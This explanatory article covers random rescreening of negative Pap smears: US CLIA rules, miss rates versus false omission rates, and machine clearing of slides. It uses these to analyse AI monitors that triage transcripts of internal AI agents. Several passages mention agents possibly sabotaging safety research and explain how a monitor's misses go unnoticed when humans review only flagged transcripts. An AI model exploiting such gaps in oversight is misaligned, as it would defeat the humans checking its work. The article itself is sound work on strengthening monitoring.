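# Random rescreening of AI-cleared cases as a check on AI triage

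## Why cleared cases need a second look

Random rescreening is a quality check on work in which a first reader sorts many cases and passes only some of them on. A second reader reviews a random sample of the cases that the first reader judged negative. The practice is most familiar from the Pap smear, which tests cells from the cervix for early signs of cervical cancer. American laboratories must reread at least 10 percent of the smears they judge negative. Companies that run AI agents now face a similar problem, because an AI system decides which records of the agents' behaviour people read.

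In triage, a first reader, either a person or a machine, looks at each case and flags or clears it. A human reader, usually a more expert one, then decides what each flagged case really is. Cleared cases go into the file, and by default nobody looks at them again. Because most cases are negative, this saves a great deal of expert time.

Reviewing only flagged cases also exposes the first reader's false alarms but not the misses. If the first reader flags a harmless case, the expert sees it, corrects it and can count it as a false alarm. If the first reader clears a case that should have gone on, the result is a miss, or false negative, which sits in the file among thousands of correct clearances. No review of flagged cases can find it, however careful. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, notes that most women with a negative Pap smear never have a biopsy, so accurate figures on misses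 are hard to get, while women with a positive result go on to the biopsy that exposes a false alarm.

### What the reader of a Pap smear does

George Papanicolaou and Herbert Traut described the cervical smear test in 1941. A clinician scrapes cells from the cervix and smears them on a glass slide, and a laboratory stains them. The aim is to find changes that could turn into cancer while a doctor can still remove them. By 1997, the death rate from invasive cervical cancer had fallen by 70 percent since the test's introduction, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some programmes now use the smear as the second test. Laboratories in Wales have tested first for the human papillomavirus, the infection behind most cervical cancers, since 2018, according to *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020).

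The first reader is a cytotechnologist, a laboratory technologist with typically about a year of special training. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* (Bengtsson and Malm, 2014) describes the task. A slide measures about 25 by 50 millimetres and holds a few hundred thousand cells. The cytotechnologist moves across it at low magnification, through around 1,000 fields of view, and switches to a stronger lens when something looks wrong, such as a nucleus that is too large or irregular, too little cell body around it, or coarse and uneven chromatin (the material in the nucleus that contains the DNA). Each slide takes five to ten minutes on average. Even at a recommended limit of 70 slides in a seven-hour day, the reader views about three fields per second.

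Suspicious slides go to a pathologist, a medical doctor who makes the final diagnosis. But according to *Informatics applied to cytology*, cytotechnologists evaluate and report most negative smears on their own. Since most smears are negative, most women's results depend on one person's reading.

In order of severity, the main results are:

- negative, meaning no sign of a precancerous change or cancer;
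- ASCUS, "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance": some surface cells look odd, but the reader cannot say why;
- LSIL, a low-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion, which is a mild change confined to the surface layer and often leads to an earlier repeat smear;
- HSIL, the high-grade form, after which a doctor typically examines the cervix and removes the lesion if the examination confirms it;
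- cancer.

The number of misses depends heavily on where on this scale "abnormal" begins. According to the CDC report, outside inspectors should count a cleared smear as a miss only if the second reading finds LSIL or worse, while laboratories checking themselves often count atypical cells too. A companion table, CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, lists a study of 435 smears from high-risk patients in which the laboratory missed 9.4 percent of the abnormal cases by the stricter definition and 25 percent by the looser one.

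Rescreening can catch a false negative when the abnormal cells are on the slide and the first reader missed them, but not when the clinician's brush missed the lesion and collected none of its cells. Readers may miss abnormal cells because blood or inflammation hides them or because attention lapses, and often there are very few of them. Macios and Nowakowski (2022), in *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening*, cite a comparison in which 34 of 43 missed smears (79 percent) held fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 5 of 45 smears (11 percent) that readers had correctly called abnormal. The missed slides are therefore harder to read than average, and a second reader may well overlook the same cells.

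Rare targets are also easier to miss. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 29 publications on visual search, mostly laboratory experiments. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, so they were much readier to answer "nothing there" and missed more targets. Their ability to tell a target from a non-target did not reliably change.

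### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a first reader reviews 10,000 cases, of which 650 are abnormal. The reader flags 600 of these and misses 50. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume no false alarms.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 600 | 50 (misses) | 650 |
| Normal | 0 (false alarms) | 9,350 | 9,350 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

May (1974), in *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests*, set out this two-by-two table for smears and stressed that the test itself supplies little of it. The laboratory knows the bottom row, 600 flagged and 9,400 cleared, and follow-up of the flagged cases fills in the left-hand column. The split of the 9,400 into 50 and 9,350 stays unknown until someone looks at cleared cases again, and so does the 650.

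Three quantities come out of the full table:

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that should be flagged: 650 / 10,000, or 6.5 percent.
- The miss rate, or false negative rate, is misses divided by all cases that should be flagged: 50 / 650, or 7.7 percent.
- The false omission rate is misses divided by all cleared cases: 50 / 9,400, or about 0.5 percent.

The prevalence is realistic for smears if "abnormal" means ASCUS or worse. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on cervical cancer screening participation* reports that 6.53 percent of 122,574 smears in Catalonia in 2021 were abnormal by that definition. The share also depends on who reads the smears. Macios and Nowakowski cite four American laboratories with similar patients where between 3.8 and 9.9 percent of results were abnormal.

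A woman with a negative result will care about the false omission rate, since it is the chance that her result is wrong. Anyone judging the first reader needs the miss rate. A low value of one does not imply a low value of the other. CDC's 1997 report gives the example of a laboratory that reads 1,000 slides, finds 20 abnormal ones and clears 980, among which a full second reading finds 5 more. Its false omission rate is 5 / 980, again about 0.5 percent, but its miss rate is 5 / 25, or 20 percent. According to the report, a miss rate of 5 percent is about the best that manual screening can achieve, and anything above 20 percent may warrant investigation. By those standards, the reader in the table above is doing well and this laboratory is at the threshold for investigation, even though their false omission rates are about the same.

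The difference lies in prevalence. With no false alarms, a miss rate *m* and a prevalence *p* give

false omission rate = *mp* / (1 − *p* + *mp*),

so when abnormal cases are rare the false omission rate is small almost regardless of how the reader performs. If only 50 cases in 10,000 were abnormal, a reader who cleared the whole pile without opening it would have a false omission rate of 0.5 percent and a miss rate of 100 percent.

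People in the field have confused the share of negative results that are wrong with the share of true cases that are missed. According to CDC's appendix, published "false negative rates" for laboratories ran from under 1 percent to 93 percent, partly because some studies had actually reported the share of negative smears that a second reading overturned. For one set of 19,474 smears, the appendix gives 2 percent for the first measure and 30 percent for the second. May reworked a 1964 study that had checked smears against biopsies and found a wider gap, with 0.95 percent of the negative results wrong and 59 percent of the cancers and immediate precursors missed. The 59 percent is shaky because it includes lesions whose cells never reached the slide, and because May had to extrapolate the number of misses from nine cases found among the minority of women with negative results who had a biopsy.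 Allowing for chance in just four of those nine cases, May put the miss rate between 46 and 74 percent.

### The same flow in the monitoring of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by writing and running code, with little supervision. AI companies use agents for internal work, including safety research and the training of new models, and worry that an agent could abuse its access, for example by sabotaging research into the risks of AI. Each run leaves a transcript of the instructions, the agent's reasoning where it is available, its actions and its outputs. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes a process in which a separate AI model, the monitor, reads transcripts after the event and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine what the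 monitor has flagged, judge whether it is concerning and decide on a response. In some systems, further filters discard part of the flagged material before it reaches a person, so a transcript can be excluded from human review at more than one stage.

The monitor has the same role as the cytotechnologist in cervical screening, and the human reviewer has the same role as the pathologist. A harmful action may take up a few lines of a long, ordinary transcript, much as a few dozen abnormal cells may lie among several hundred thousand. Cervical screening already uses machines as first readers, and one approved system may clear about a quarter of slides without any human reading them. In both settings, reviewing only the flagged cases gives a good idea of how often the first reader raises a false alarm but doesn't show how often it misses something.

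### What a second reading is for

Laboratories reread cleared smears to catch individual misses, measure the miss rate and keep first readers careful. The same procedure can serve all three aims, so they are easy to confuse, but it does not serve them equally well.

Catching misses is the aim that matters most directly to patients. Sanford Health's *Quality Assurance*, an American health system's description of its own practice, says that supervisory staff reread about 10 percent of negative cases to confirm the diagnosis and reduce false negatives. But rereading a random tenth finds few of the women whose smears were misread. In the example above, rereading 940 of the 9,400 cleared cases would find about 5 of the 50 misses, provided the second reader overlooked nothing. Rereading every case takes a lot of work and may find few errors. When a Rhode Island hospital reread almost 30,000 slides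 in 1993, after federal inspectors had found substantial deficiencies, it found that the laboratory had been right in 99.4 percent of cases. A laboratory that mainly wants to catch misses does better to select cases where a miss is more likely, such as smears from women with an earlier abnormal result.

The next smear also gives women some protection. CDC calculates that with a miss rate of 25 percent, three yearly smears would all miss the same lesion only 1.6 percent of the time. That figure depends on the three errors being independent, and they may not be, because a lesion that sheds few cells one year may also shed few the next.

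The random tenth is much more useful for measurement. Five misses among 940 randomly chosen cases suggest about 50 among all 9,400, and adding the 600 abnormal cases already found gives the miss rate of 50 / 650. Scaling up from 5 to 50 is valid only because the cases were chosen at random. A sample of high-risk smears would contain a higher share of misses than the rest, so scaling up from it would exaggerate the total. CDC's report says that focused review can help find problem areas, such as a particular member of staff, but that only random rescreening can yield a laboratory's miss rate or a fair comparison between laboratories. Even random rescreening underestimates the miss rate if the second reader also misses cases, and the error can be large. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* notes that most American laboratories report detection rates well above 95 percent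 from rescreening, while large blinded studies find roughly 80 percent.

The remaining aim assumes that people work more carefully when they know someone may check. Laboratories do use second readings to monitor individual performance. In *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (2025), 399 of 451 laboratories said they record how often the pathologist disagrees with the cytologist. A consensus conference reported by Neal, Brainard and colleagues (2013) in *Prospective and Retrospective Review of Gynecologic Cytopathology* recommended regular feedback to both professions. Direct evidence that such monitoring makes anyone miss fewer abnormal smears is harder to find. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, hospital staff's hand-cleaning rate was 24 percentage points higher when they knew they were being observed,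 but remembering to wash one's hands is a different task from spotting a few abnormal cells.

In visual search experiments, Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right strengthened their bias towards answering "nothing there", probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that answer. A cytotechnologist who hears about every clearance that a second reader upholds could drift the same way. Mixing in known positives looks more promising. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. For 50 of the students, they scattered 50 extra displays with a known T through one round and gave feedback only on those. The other 52 got 50 extra displays, half of them with a T, in a single block midway, also with feedback. Both groups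 found more of the real targets than in a round without the extra displays. The gain seems to come from making targets feel less rare, and it depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones.

Rereading a sample of cleared transcripts does not by itself improve an AI monitor with fixed settings. The monitor improves only when the people who run it see what it missed and change its instructions, its training or the threshold at which it flags transcripts.

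## The rules that require negative Pap smears to be reread

Federal law requires American laboratories to reread some of their negative Pap smears. In the 1980s, the media reported intensively on poor practice in cytology laboratories and on charges that the government was lax in enforcing its rules. According to CDC, this coverage contributed to the passage of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, or CLIA. The Act sets standards for laboratories that test human specimens and requires "random rescreening of cytology specimens determined to be in the benign category", as CDC and CMS (2003) quote it in the final rule that shaped the present regulations. CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, enforces the Act, and did so in the 1990s under its earlier name, the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA).

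The detailed requirements are in section 493.1274 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. CMS publishes a manual for inspectors on how to apply them. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix C* (2024) announced a revision in December 2024 that, among other changes, clarified the guidance on annual cytology statistics. The September 2025 version, CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), keeps the 10 percent requirement.

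### Drawing the 10 percent sample

A laboratory must review slides from at least 10 percent of the gynecologic cases that its cytotechnologists or cytology supervisors have interpreted as negative. It must select the cases at random from the total caseload, and a second reader must look at every slide in each selected case. The second reader may be a technical supervisor (in practice a pathologist), a cytology general supervisor, or a cytotechnologist with the experience required of a general supervisor. When asked whether the first reader could also do the rereading, CDC and CMS listed these qualified people and did not expressly rule out the first reader.

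CMS adds that the laboratory's procedure should keep first readers from knowing which slides will be reread. If they knew, they could read those slides more carefully than the rest, and the sample would make the laboratory look more accurate than it is. But the second reader knows that a colleague has already judged every slide in the 10 percent review negative.

The sample must also include patients whose available information suggests a higher than average probability of cervical cancer, which is hard to reconcile with random selection. Under CMS guidance, laboratories should set criteria so that the random negatives include such patients "when possible". New York State's Wadsworth Center (2015), answering comments on the state's own standards, explained that the federal rule does not require laboratories to reread every high-risk case, though some may want to. A laboratory that draws a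 large enough sample from its whole caseload will include some high-risk women by chance. If it deliberately adds more, it has a better chance of finding missed cases, but it must count the added cases separately before it extrapolates its findings to all negative smears.

The second reader must finish rereading the selected cases before the laboratory reports their results. One professional organisation opposed this condition, but CDC and CMS kept it. A woman whose smear is selected therefore benefits from both readings, and the laboratory can correct a miss before anyone has acted on it.

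A laboratory that consists of one technical supervisor, or that employs only pathologists qualified as technical supervisors, is exempt from the 10 percent review. The rule applies only to cases read by cytotechnologists and general supervisors, so it excludes smears that a pathologist screens alone. These laboratories must still run a programme to detect errors, including the look-back reviews, biopsy comparisons and statistics described below.

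The requirement was criticised even before it took effect. During the consultation on the regulations, one organisation called the 10 percent rescreen a statistically invalid way to reduce false negatives and wanted a goal-oriented system instead. CDC and CMS answered that the statute requires random rescreening, that 10 percent is a minimum and only one of several controls, and that government contractors had often found discrepancies when they reread as little as 0.1 percent of a laboratory's caseload. Those findings show that a small sample can expose errors, but they don't answer the objection that rereading a tenth of the slides leaves most errors undetected. In 2006 James Little, a pathologist and CDC consultant, made much the same criticism to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee (CLIAC), which advises the government on these rules. He said abnormal smears are so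 uncommon that a 10 percent rescreen is not the most effective tool for finding missed cases.

Gill (2012) made a different complaint in a public comment to the same committee, arguing that rescreening is likely to be less sensitive than the first screening and that requiring a "qualified" reviewer does not guarantee a good one. Gill cited a laboratory that reread 200,000 Pap tests in three months and reported no screening errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists. If the work was evenly spread, that is about 3,000 rereadings per person. At the false omission rate of 0.5 percent used in the earlier example, each person should have had around 15 misses. Hasty rereading is a much more likely explanation than perfect screening for half the staff having none, and the 10 percent rule includes no way to tell which occurred.

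### Look-backs, biopsies and annual counts

Section 493.1274 requires several checks besides the random sample, the most demanding of which is a look-back review. When a patient has a current finding of HSIL, adenocarcinoma (a cancer of gland cells) or another malignancy, the laboratory must reread all the negative smears it received from her in the previous five years, if it still has access to them. If it finds a significant discrepancy that will affect her current care, it must notify her physician and issue an amended report, clearly marked as a correction. CMS's guidance is that the laboratory should promptly send the amended report to everyone known to have received the original.

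Many cytology organisations thought a five-year look-back was excessive and proposed rereading only the two most recent smears. CDC and CMS refused because the statute requires rescreening all available earlier specimens. The regulation requires less than the statutory language they quoted, which applies to "each abnormal cytological result" and has no five-year limit. Laboratories set their own time frames for the look-back but must finish in a timely manner.

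A look-back concentrates effort where a miss is both likely and serious, and it can show a laboratory what kind of cell its staff overlook. But it covers only women whose disease was found in a later smear. It leaves out women whose lesions every reader missed and women who never came back. The proportion of misses among the reread slides is therefore a poor guide to the proportion in the whole file.

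Laboratories must also compare each cytology report of HSIL or cancer with the biopsy report, where one is available, and work out the cause of any disagreement. This comparison mostly checks flagged cases, since few women with a negative smear have a biopsy.

Once a year, the laboratory has to count:

- the cases it examined, by specimen type and by diagnosis;
- the cases of HSIL or cancer for which it had a biopsy result, and those in which smear and biopsy disagreed;
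- the negative smears that any rescreening moved up to LSIL or worse.

The last count is the closest the regulation comes to measuring misses, but laboratories only have to report the number of reclassified smears, not a miss rate. The count also covers "any rescreen", so a laboratory can add together misses from the random tenth, extra high-risk cases and look-backs. A laboratory that wants its miss rate has to keep the results from the random tenth separate, which the regulation allows but does not require.

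### Limits on each reader's workload

Rereading also helps determine how many slides a person may screen. The federal limit is 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours and counted across all the laboratories where the person works. The limit falls in proportion for shorter days, so someone who screens for four hours may look at 50 slides. CMS says the figure is an absolute maximum, not a performance target. Slides that a cytotechnologist rereads for the 10 percent review also count towards the limit.

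Below that ceiling, the technical supervisor must set a workload limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months. The limit is based on a review of 10 percent of the cases the screener judged negative, and on how often the screener's reading of abnormal cases agrees with the supervisor's. The laboratory must also compare each screener's results with its overall statistics, record the reasons for any deviation and take corrective action where appropriate. This gives screeners a reason to be careful, since poor results on reread cases can lower their limit.

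The data may be inadequate for such decisions. If a laboratory rereads 600 of one screener's negative smears in six months and the false omission rate is 0.5 percent, it would find about three misses, and a difference between two and five could easily be luck. Some commenters on the rules objected that small laboratories have too few cases for a valid comparison, and that screeners who receive smears from different clinics see different kinds of patients. The agencies kept the comparison but allowed laboratories to document such circumstances. A more careful assessment takes considerable effort. In a CDC study described in CLIAC's *Summary Report* (1999), pairs of evaluators reread 500 smears for each of 85 screeners, and a representative of the American Society of Cytopathology still objected that 500 might be too few in some cases.

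Semi-automated systems make it harder to count slides toward the daily limit. With some of them, a computer selects fields on the slide, and the cytotechnologist looks only at those unless something seems wrong, in which case they read the full slide. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves such devices, published a counting formula that CAP Today's *FDA guidance* (2010) reproduces. A slide read in full counts as 1, a slide with only the selected fields viewed counts as 0.5, and a slide that needs both counts as 1.5. A cytotechnologist who views the selected fields on 90 slides and then reads 30 of those in full has used 75 of the 100 slides allowed per day (60 × 0.5 + 30 × 1.5).

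### Inspections and closed laboratories

Inspectors visit cytology laboratories at least every two years. In the 1990s HCFA also paid a contractor to carry out specialised surveys, some after complaints and others at randomly chosen laboratories. The contractor's cytotechnologists reread at least 0.1 percent of each laboratory's annual volume, and no fewer than 100 specimens, including work by every screener and pathologist. If their findings differed from the laboratory's often or seriously enough, HCFA could have more slides reread and send a pathologist.

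A sample of 100 negative smears can reveal gross failure, but it is too small to separate a good laboratory from a mediocre one. If a laboratory had a false omission rate of 0.5 percent, the contractor would find, on average, one miss in every two such samples. The contractor also checked staining, record-keeping and quality procedures, where problems are easier to see. Between 1989 and 1996, HCFA's surveys covered 263 laboratories and found serious deficiencies in 108 (41 percent). The share fell from 44 percent in the first two years to 38 percent in the last two, which suggests some improvement, although the mix of complaints and random visits may also have changed.

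HCFA could order a plan of correction, monitor a laboratory on site, fine it, stop Medicare payments, or limit, suspend or revoke its certificate. Between 1992 and 1994 it closed ten cytology laboratories that it considered a threat to public health, fewer than 1 percent of those certified.

Each closure left women with negative results from a laboratory the government no longer trusted. A working group convened by CDC and the association of state public health laboratory directors considered whether officials should have the old slides reread or advise every woman whose latest smear had gone to the laboratory to have a new one. The group preferred a new smear because it can reveal lesions the laboratory missed as well as any later changes, which an old slide can't show. But this approach depends on women coming back. The group advised health departments to work through the women's own doctors,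 make special efforts to reach women whom mainstream media do not, and settle in advance who would pay. Women could still ask for a rereading of their old slide, which federal rules require laboratories to keep for five years.

The group did see a use for rereading old slides to find out whether errors cluster around one cytotechnologist or a few clinics. If they do, officials can target the rest of the search.

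### The British alternative: a quick look at every slide

British laboratories instead had a second reader spend about 60 seconds on every slide that the first reader had judged negative. The screening programme adopted this rapid rescreening because it judged the method as sensitive as fully rereading 10 percent of those slides.

The two designs take broadly similar work. Fully rereading 100 out of 1,000 negative smears takes 8 to 17 hours at five to ten minutes per slide, and looking at all 1,000 for a minute each takes about 17 hours.

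The quick look needs to catch only a small share of the misses to match the American method. In the earlier example, a random tenth of the cleared cases would contain about five of the 50 misses, and a second reader who recognises 80 percent of missed cases would find four. The quick look covers all 50, so it would also find four if it caught just 8 percent of them. If it caught a third, it would find about four times as many as the American method. A method could therefore be "as sensitive as full rereading of 10 percent" and still overlook nine misses in ten.

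It is harder to work out how far above 8 percent a quick look gets, because missed slides differ from typical abnormal slides. Most hold few abnormal cells, as Macios and Nowakowski's figures show, and a reader who spends a minute on a slide is especially likely to overlook a small group of cells. A trial in which reviewers glance at a mixture of normal and ordinary abnormal slides would therefore overstate how well the method works. The relevant test uses slides that a competent first reader has cleared by mistake.

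The American design is clearly better for measuring the miss rate. If a 60-second review finds 20 misses, the laboratory cannot tell whether there were 25 or 200 in total unless it knows what fraction of misses its reviewers catch in that time. According to CDC, rescreening to measure a miss rate should follow the same procedure as the original screening, with the reader examining the whole slide field by field. A 60-second review is less thorough than that, and an exhaustive search is also unsuitable because it is more thorough than normal practice. A laboratory that relied on 60-second reviews would need to reread a random subset of slides in full to estimate how many misses the reviews overlooked.

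The two methods are closer in how well they keep first readers careful. Under the British method, a colleague checks all of a screener's negative slides, but only briefly, and some screeners might come to rely on the second look. Under the American method, any given slide has a one in ten chance of being fully reread, the screener does not know which ones will be, and the findings are used in setting the screener's own workload limit. The American method looks somewhat better at keeping screeners careful, although this judgement is based on its design, not on a trial comparing the two.

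### Slides that no person has read

The 10 percent rule does not appear to apply when a machine clears a slide and no human looks at it, because the regulation covers cases "interpreted by individuals" with the qualifications of a cytotechnologist or general supervisor. CDC and CMS likewise describe the requirement as a re-evaluation of 10 percent of the cases that cytotechnologists have interpreted as negative. They knew about such machines when they wrote this, since the same document explains that workload limits do not apply to automated systems that identify smears needing no human examination.

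The opposite reading has some support. The statute refers to specimens "determined to be in the benign category" without specifying who or what determined it, so it could cover a machine's decision. The regulation also has a separate paragraph on automated screening devices, which requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions and meet the "applicable requirements" of the general quality rules. But that paragraph does not list the 10 percent review among those requirements, and the review's own wording limits it to human readings.

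Neither the 2003 rule nor the current inspection manual fully settles whether laboratories must reread machine-cleared slides. The manual recognises that some devices remove a percentage of slides from the workload, and it has inspectors ask how the laboratory makes sure that it archives the correct ones. This checks for mix-ups, in which a slide set aside for a human reader is archived by mistake, but it does not test whether the machine was right about the slides it cleared. A laboratory therefore seems to have no federal duty to reread a random tenth of its machine-cleared slides unless the manufacturer's instructions call for it.

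The regulators' earlier decisions about machines support the same conclusion. In the mid-1990s the available devices only rescreened smears that people had already called negative. One of them, the AutoPap 300 QC, scored those smears and picked out the most suspicious for a second human reading. The FDA approved it in 1995 to replace random selection of slides, and in March 1996 HCFA confirmed that laboratories could use it to choose slides for quality control, according to In Vivo (1996). At a meeting that month, recorded in CLIAC's *Summary Report* (1996), an HCFA official said that laboratories using the new devices would comply with CLIA if they followed the manufacturers' instructions. The presenter for AutoPap asked the committee to have the regulation reworded to expressly allow cases selected by machine. The chairman replied that changing the text would be a long and laborious process,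 and the regulation still calls for random selection.

HCFA's decision made sense as a way to catch misses. The presenter reported that AutoPap had detected 34 percent of the false negatives in a clinical evaluation of 12,000 slides, while a random tenth of the slides would contain only 10 percent of them on average. But a laboratory that uses AutoPap to select the slides for rereading no longer has the random sample it needs to measure its miss rate.

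CAP Today's *How Pap test automation is playing out* describes how Kaiser, an American health system, combined the two uses of machines. The FocalPoint device ranked slides by how likely they were to be abnormal, and the laboratory filed around 20 percent of cases as negative without a person reading them. For the rest, Kaiser could let the machine direct the rescreening of negatives, which its computer system had previously selected at random. A laboratory that works this way can satisfy the federal quality rules without randomly sampling any of its cleared slides, whether a person or a machine cleared them.

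How far laboratory rules apply to AI was still in dispute in August 2026. The College of American Pathologists, which inspects and accredits laboratories under CLIA, holds that CLIA imposes quality requirements beyond the manufacturer's FDA-authorised instructions, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). It says laboratories that use AI should set up their own controls, performance measures and procedures for detecting drift in a system's performance. Rereading a random sample of machine-cleared cases would be an obvious way to do that, but the College's general position does not make it a federal requirement.

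## Machines that clear slides without a human reader

In May 1998 the FDA approved the AutoPap Primary Screening System, a machine developed by the American company NeoPath that could clear Pap smears without any person looking at them. BD later acquired the system and renamed it the FocalPoint Slide Profiler. Its predecessor, the AutoPap 300 QC, and the rival PAPNET could only select slides for rereading from those that people had already cleared.

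### How AutoPap sorts slides

AutoPap scans each slide at several magnifications and takes high-resolution images of selected fields. Its processors score each field on the features of single cells, cell groups and thick clumps (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009, *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*). They then combine the field scores into a single slide score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the slide is more likely to contain a significant abnormality.

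The machine puts up to 25 percent of the slides it successfully processes, those with the lowest scores, into a category called "no further review". The laboratory can report these slides as negative and archive them unread. Cytotechnologists screen the rest, which the machine also ranks. In the version described in *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, the ranks run from 1, the most suspicious, to 5, and slides that need another run or had a processing problem go into separate categories.

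The 25 percent ceiling limits the machine's share of the work but not the number of misses, which depends on how well the score separates abnormal slides from normal ones. Pantanowitz and colleagues list several relevant studies. In one from 1999, the machine ranked HSIL slides in the top three fifths, and in one from 2002 it ranked every slide with HSIL or worse in the top two fifths. If severe lesions collect at the top, the bottom should hold few of them. But these studies can only track lesions that somebody has found, so a slide with a lesion that both people and the machine missed counts as normal.

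According to the FDA's approval statement, reproduced in beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, the device is not intended for slides the laboratory has designated "high risk". The laboratory has to remove these slides before the machine sorts the rest. This protects the women most likely to have a lesion. It also lowers the prevalence of lesions among the slides the machine may clear, so a low false omission rate among cleared slides is partly due to the laboratory's selection.

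According to the same statement, the machine also identifies at least 15 percent of all successfully processed slides for "a second manual review". These must come from the slides that people screen, since a slide can only have a second manual review if it has had a first, so the review does not check the machine's own clearances. Pantanowitz and colleagues describe it as a quality-control rescreen of "qualified negative cases" that exceeds the federal 10 percent. They also say that laboratories can archive the no-further-review slides without anyone examining them.

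In a laboratory that processes 10,000 slides, the machine would clear roughly 2,500, and nobody would read them. Cytotechnologists would screen the other 7,500 or so, and at least 1,500 of those would get a second reading if the first was negative. The machine chooses the slides for second reading, presumably from its scores, as the AutoPap 300 QC did. Because this is a targeted sample, the misses found in it cannot be used to estimate a miss rate, even for the slides that people cleared.

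A person might still look at one of the 2,500 slides years later, because the five-year look-back covers all of a woman's earlier negative smears and does not seem to exempt those that a machine cleared. But this first human reading would happen only after a later smear had shown HSIL or cancer.

Sorting may help the cytotechnologists a little, because readers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If 650 of the 10,000 slides are abnormal and nearly all of them go to people, the prevalence among the slides people read rises from 6.5 to about 8.7 percent. That increase should make the readers more alert, though probably only slightly at these levels.

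### From refusal in 1996 to approval in 1998

NeoPath applied in June 1996 to use its AutoPap technology for initial screening. That September, the FDA's outside advisers on pathology devices recommended against approval and called for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with conventional review, according to *In Brief*, an item in the medical device newsletter The Gray Sheet. At the end of 1997, no machine was approved for the first reading of a smear.

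NeoPath submitted the new data in August 1997. The Gray Sheet reported that the data covered about 31,500 slides and that, according to the company, AutoPap was statistically superior to current practice in identifying a range of atypical smears. On 28 January 1998 the advisers voted 8-0 that the data were adequate and that the FDA should approve the device with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. The FDA did so on 5 May. It later extended the approval to liquid-based slides, for which the clinician rinses the sample into a vial of preservative and the laboratory deposits the cells in a thin, even layer. That decision, whose text PubAnnotation reproduces, keeps the 25 and 15 percent figures and the exclusion of high-risk slides.

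In the trial, described by Wilbur, Prey and colleagues (1998) in *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology*, laboratories first handled the slides in the usual way, with screening by a cytotechnologist and random rescreening of 10 percent. AutoPap then processed the same slides and placed the lowest-ranking ones, about a quarter of the total, in the no-further-review group. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the study included more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories and that AutoPap reduced both false negatives and false positives.

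The trial therefore compared two complete workflows. One used human readers and a random recheck of a tenth of the slides they cleared, and the other used a machine, human readers and a targeted second review. The second workflow can find more abnormal slides overall even if the machine is worse than a person at clearing slides. Suppose there are the usual 10,000 slides, 650 of them abnormal, and a human miss rate of 7.7 percent. In the conventional workflow, first readers find 600 abnormal slides and the random recheck adds about 5, for a total of 605. If the machine in the new workflow wrongly clears 5 abnormal slides, first readers find about 595 of the remaining 645. If targeted review then recovers a third of the 50 they missed, the total is about 612, seven more than in the conventional workflow. The FDA had good reason to approve a device with such a result, but a person would probably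 have flagged the five slides the machine wrongly cleared, and nobody will check those women's negative results.

### British evidence on the cleared slides

Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) compared manual reading with automation-assisted reading in *MAVARIC*, a randomised trial in Greater Manchester, and looked separately at the no-further-review category. They assigned one-third of the samples to manual reading alone and two-thirds to both methods, with the worse of the two results determining the woman's care. They judged success by how well each method detected CIN2+, meaning cervical intraepithelial neoplasia of grade 2 or worse. This diagnosis of precancer or cancer is made from a biopsy, so it is firmer than a second opinion on a slide.

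Automation-assisted reading as a whole was 8 percent less sensitive than manual reading in relative terms, and the trial report found no justification for introducing it. The no-further-review category did much better. Had laboratories used it only for routine screening samples, they would have missed fewer than 1 percent of CIN2+ cases. A random set of slides would have contained about the same share of the CIN2+ cases as of all slides, so the machine's ranking was clearly useful.

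This measurement was possible because, in the paired design, a person also read every slide that the machine would have cleared. The design could not detect lesions that both missed, since a woman with two negative readings would not normally have a biopsy. The figure of under 1 percent is therefore a share of the lesions that doctors found through at least one of the two methods.

After the trial, the English cervical screening programme told laboratories that it had approved the no-further-review technology, according to LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*. Wales ran its own validation, CAESAR, published as *A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology* (2019). Four Welsh laboratories had processed 45,317 liquid-based samples with FocalPoint between 2006 and 2011, and the machine had placed 8,130, or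 18 percent, in the no-further-review category. The researchers compared these with 93,473 slides that people had screened as negative, counting the women in each group diagnosed by biopsy with CIN2 or worse within two years and within three years.

At both points, fewer women in the machine group than in the manual group had such a diagnosis (P = .043 and P = .027). The difference was in precancers, which were about half as common in the machine group. Cancer rates were similar. CAESAR concluded that the machine's negative results were more reliable than those of manual screening.

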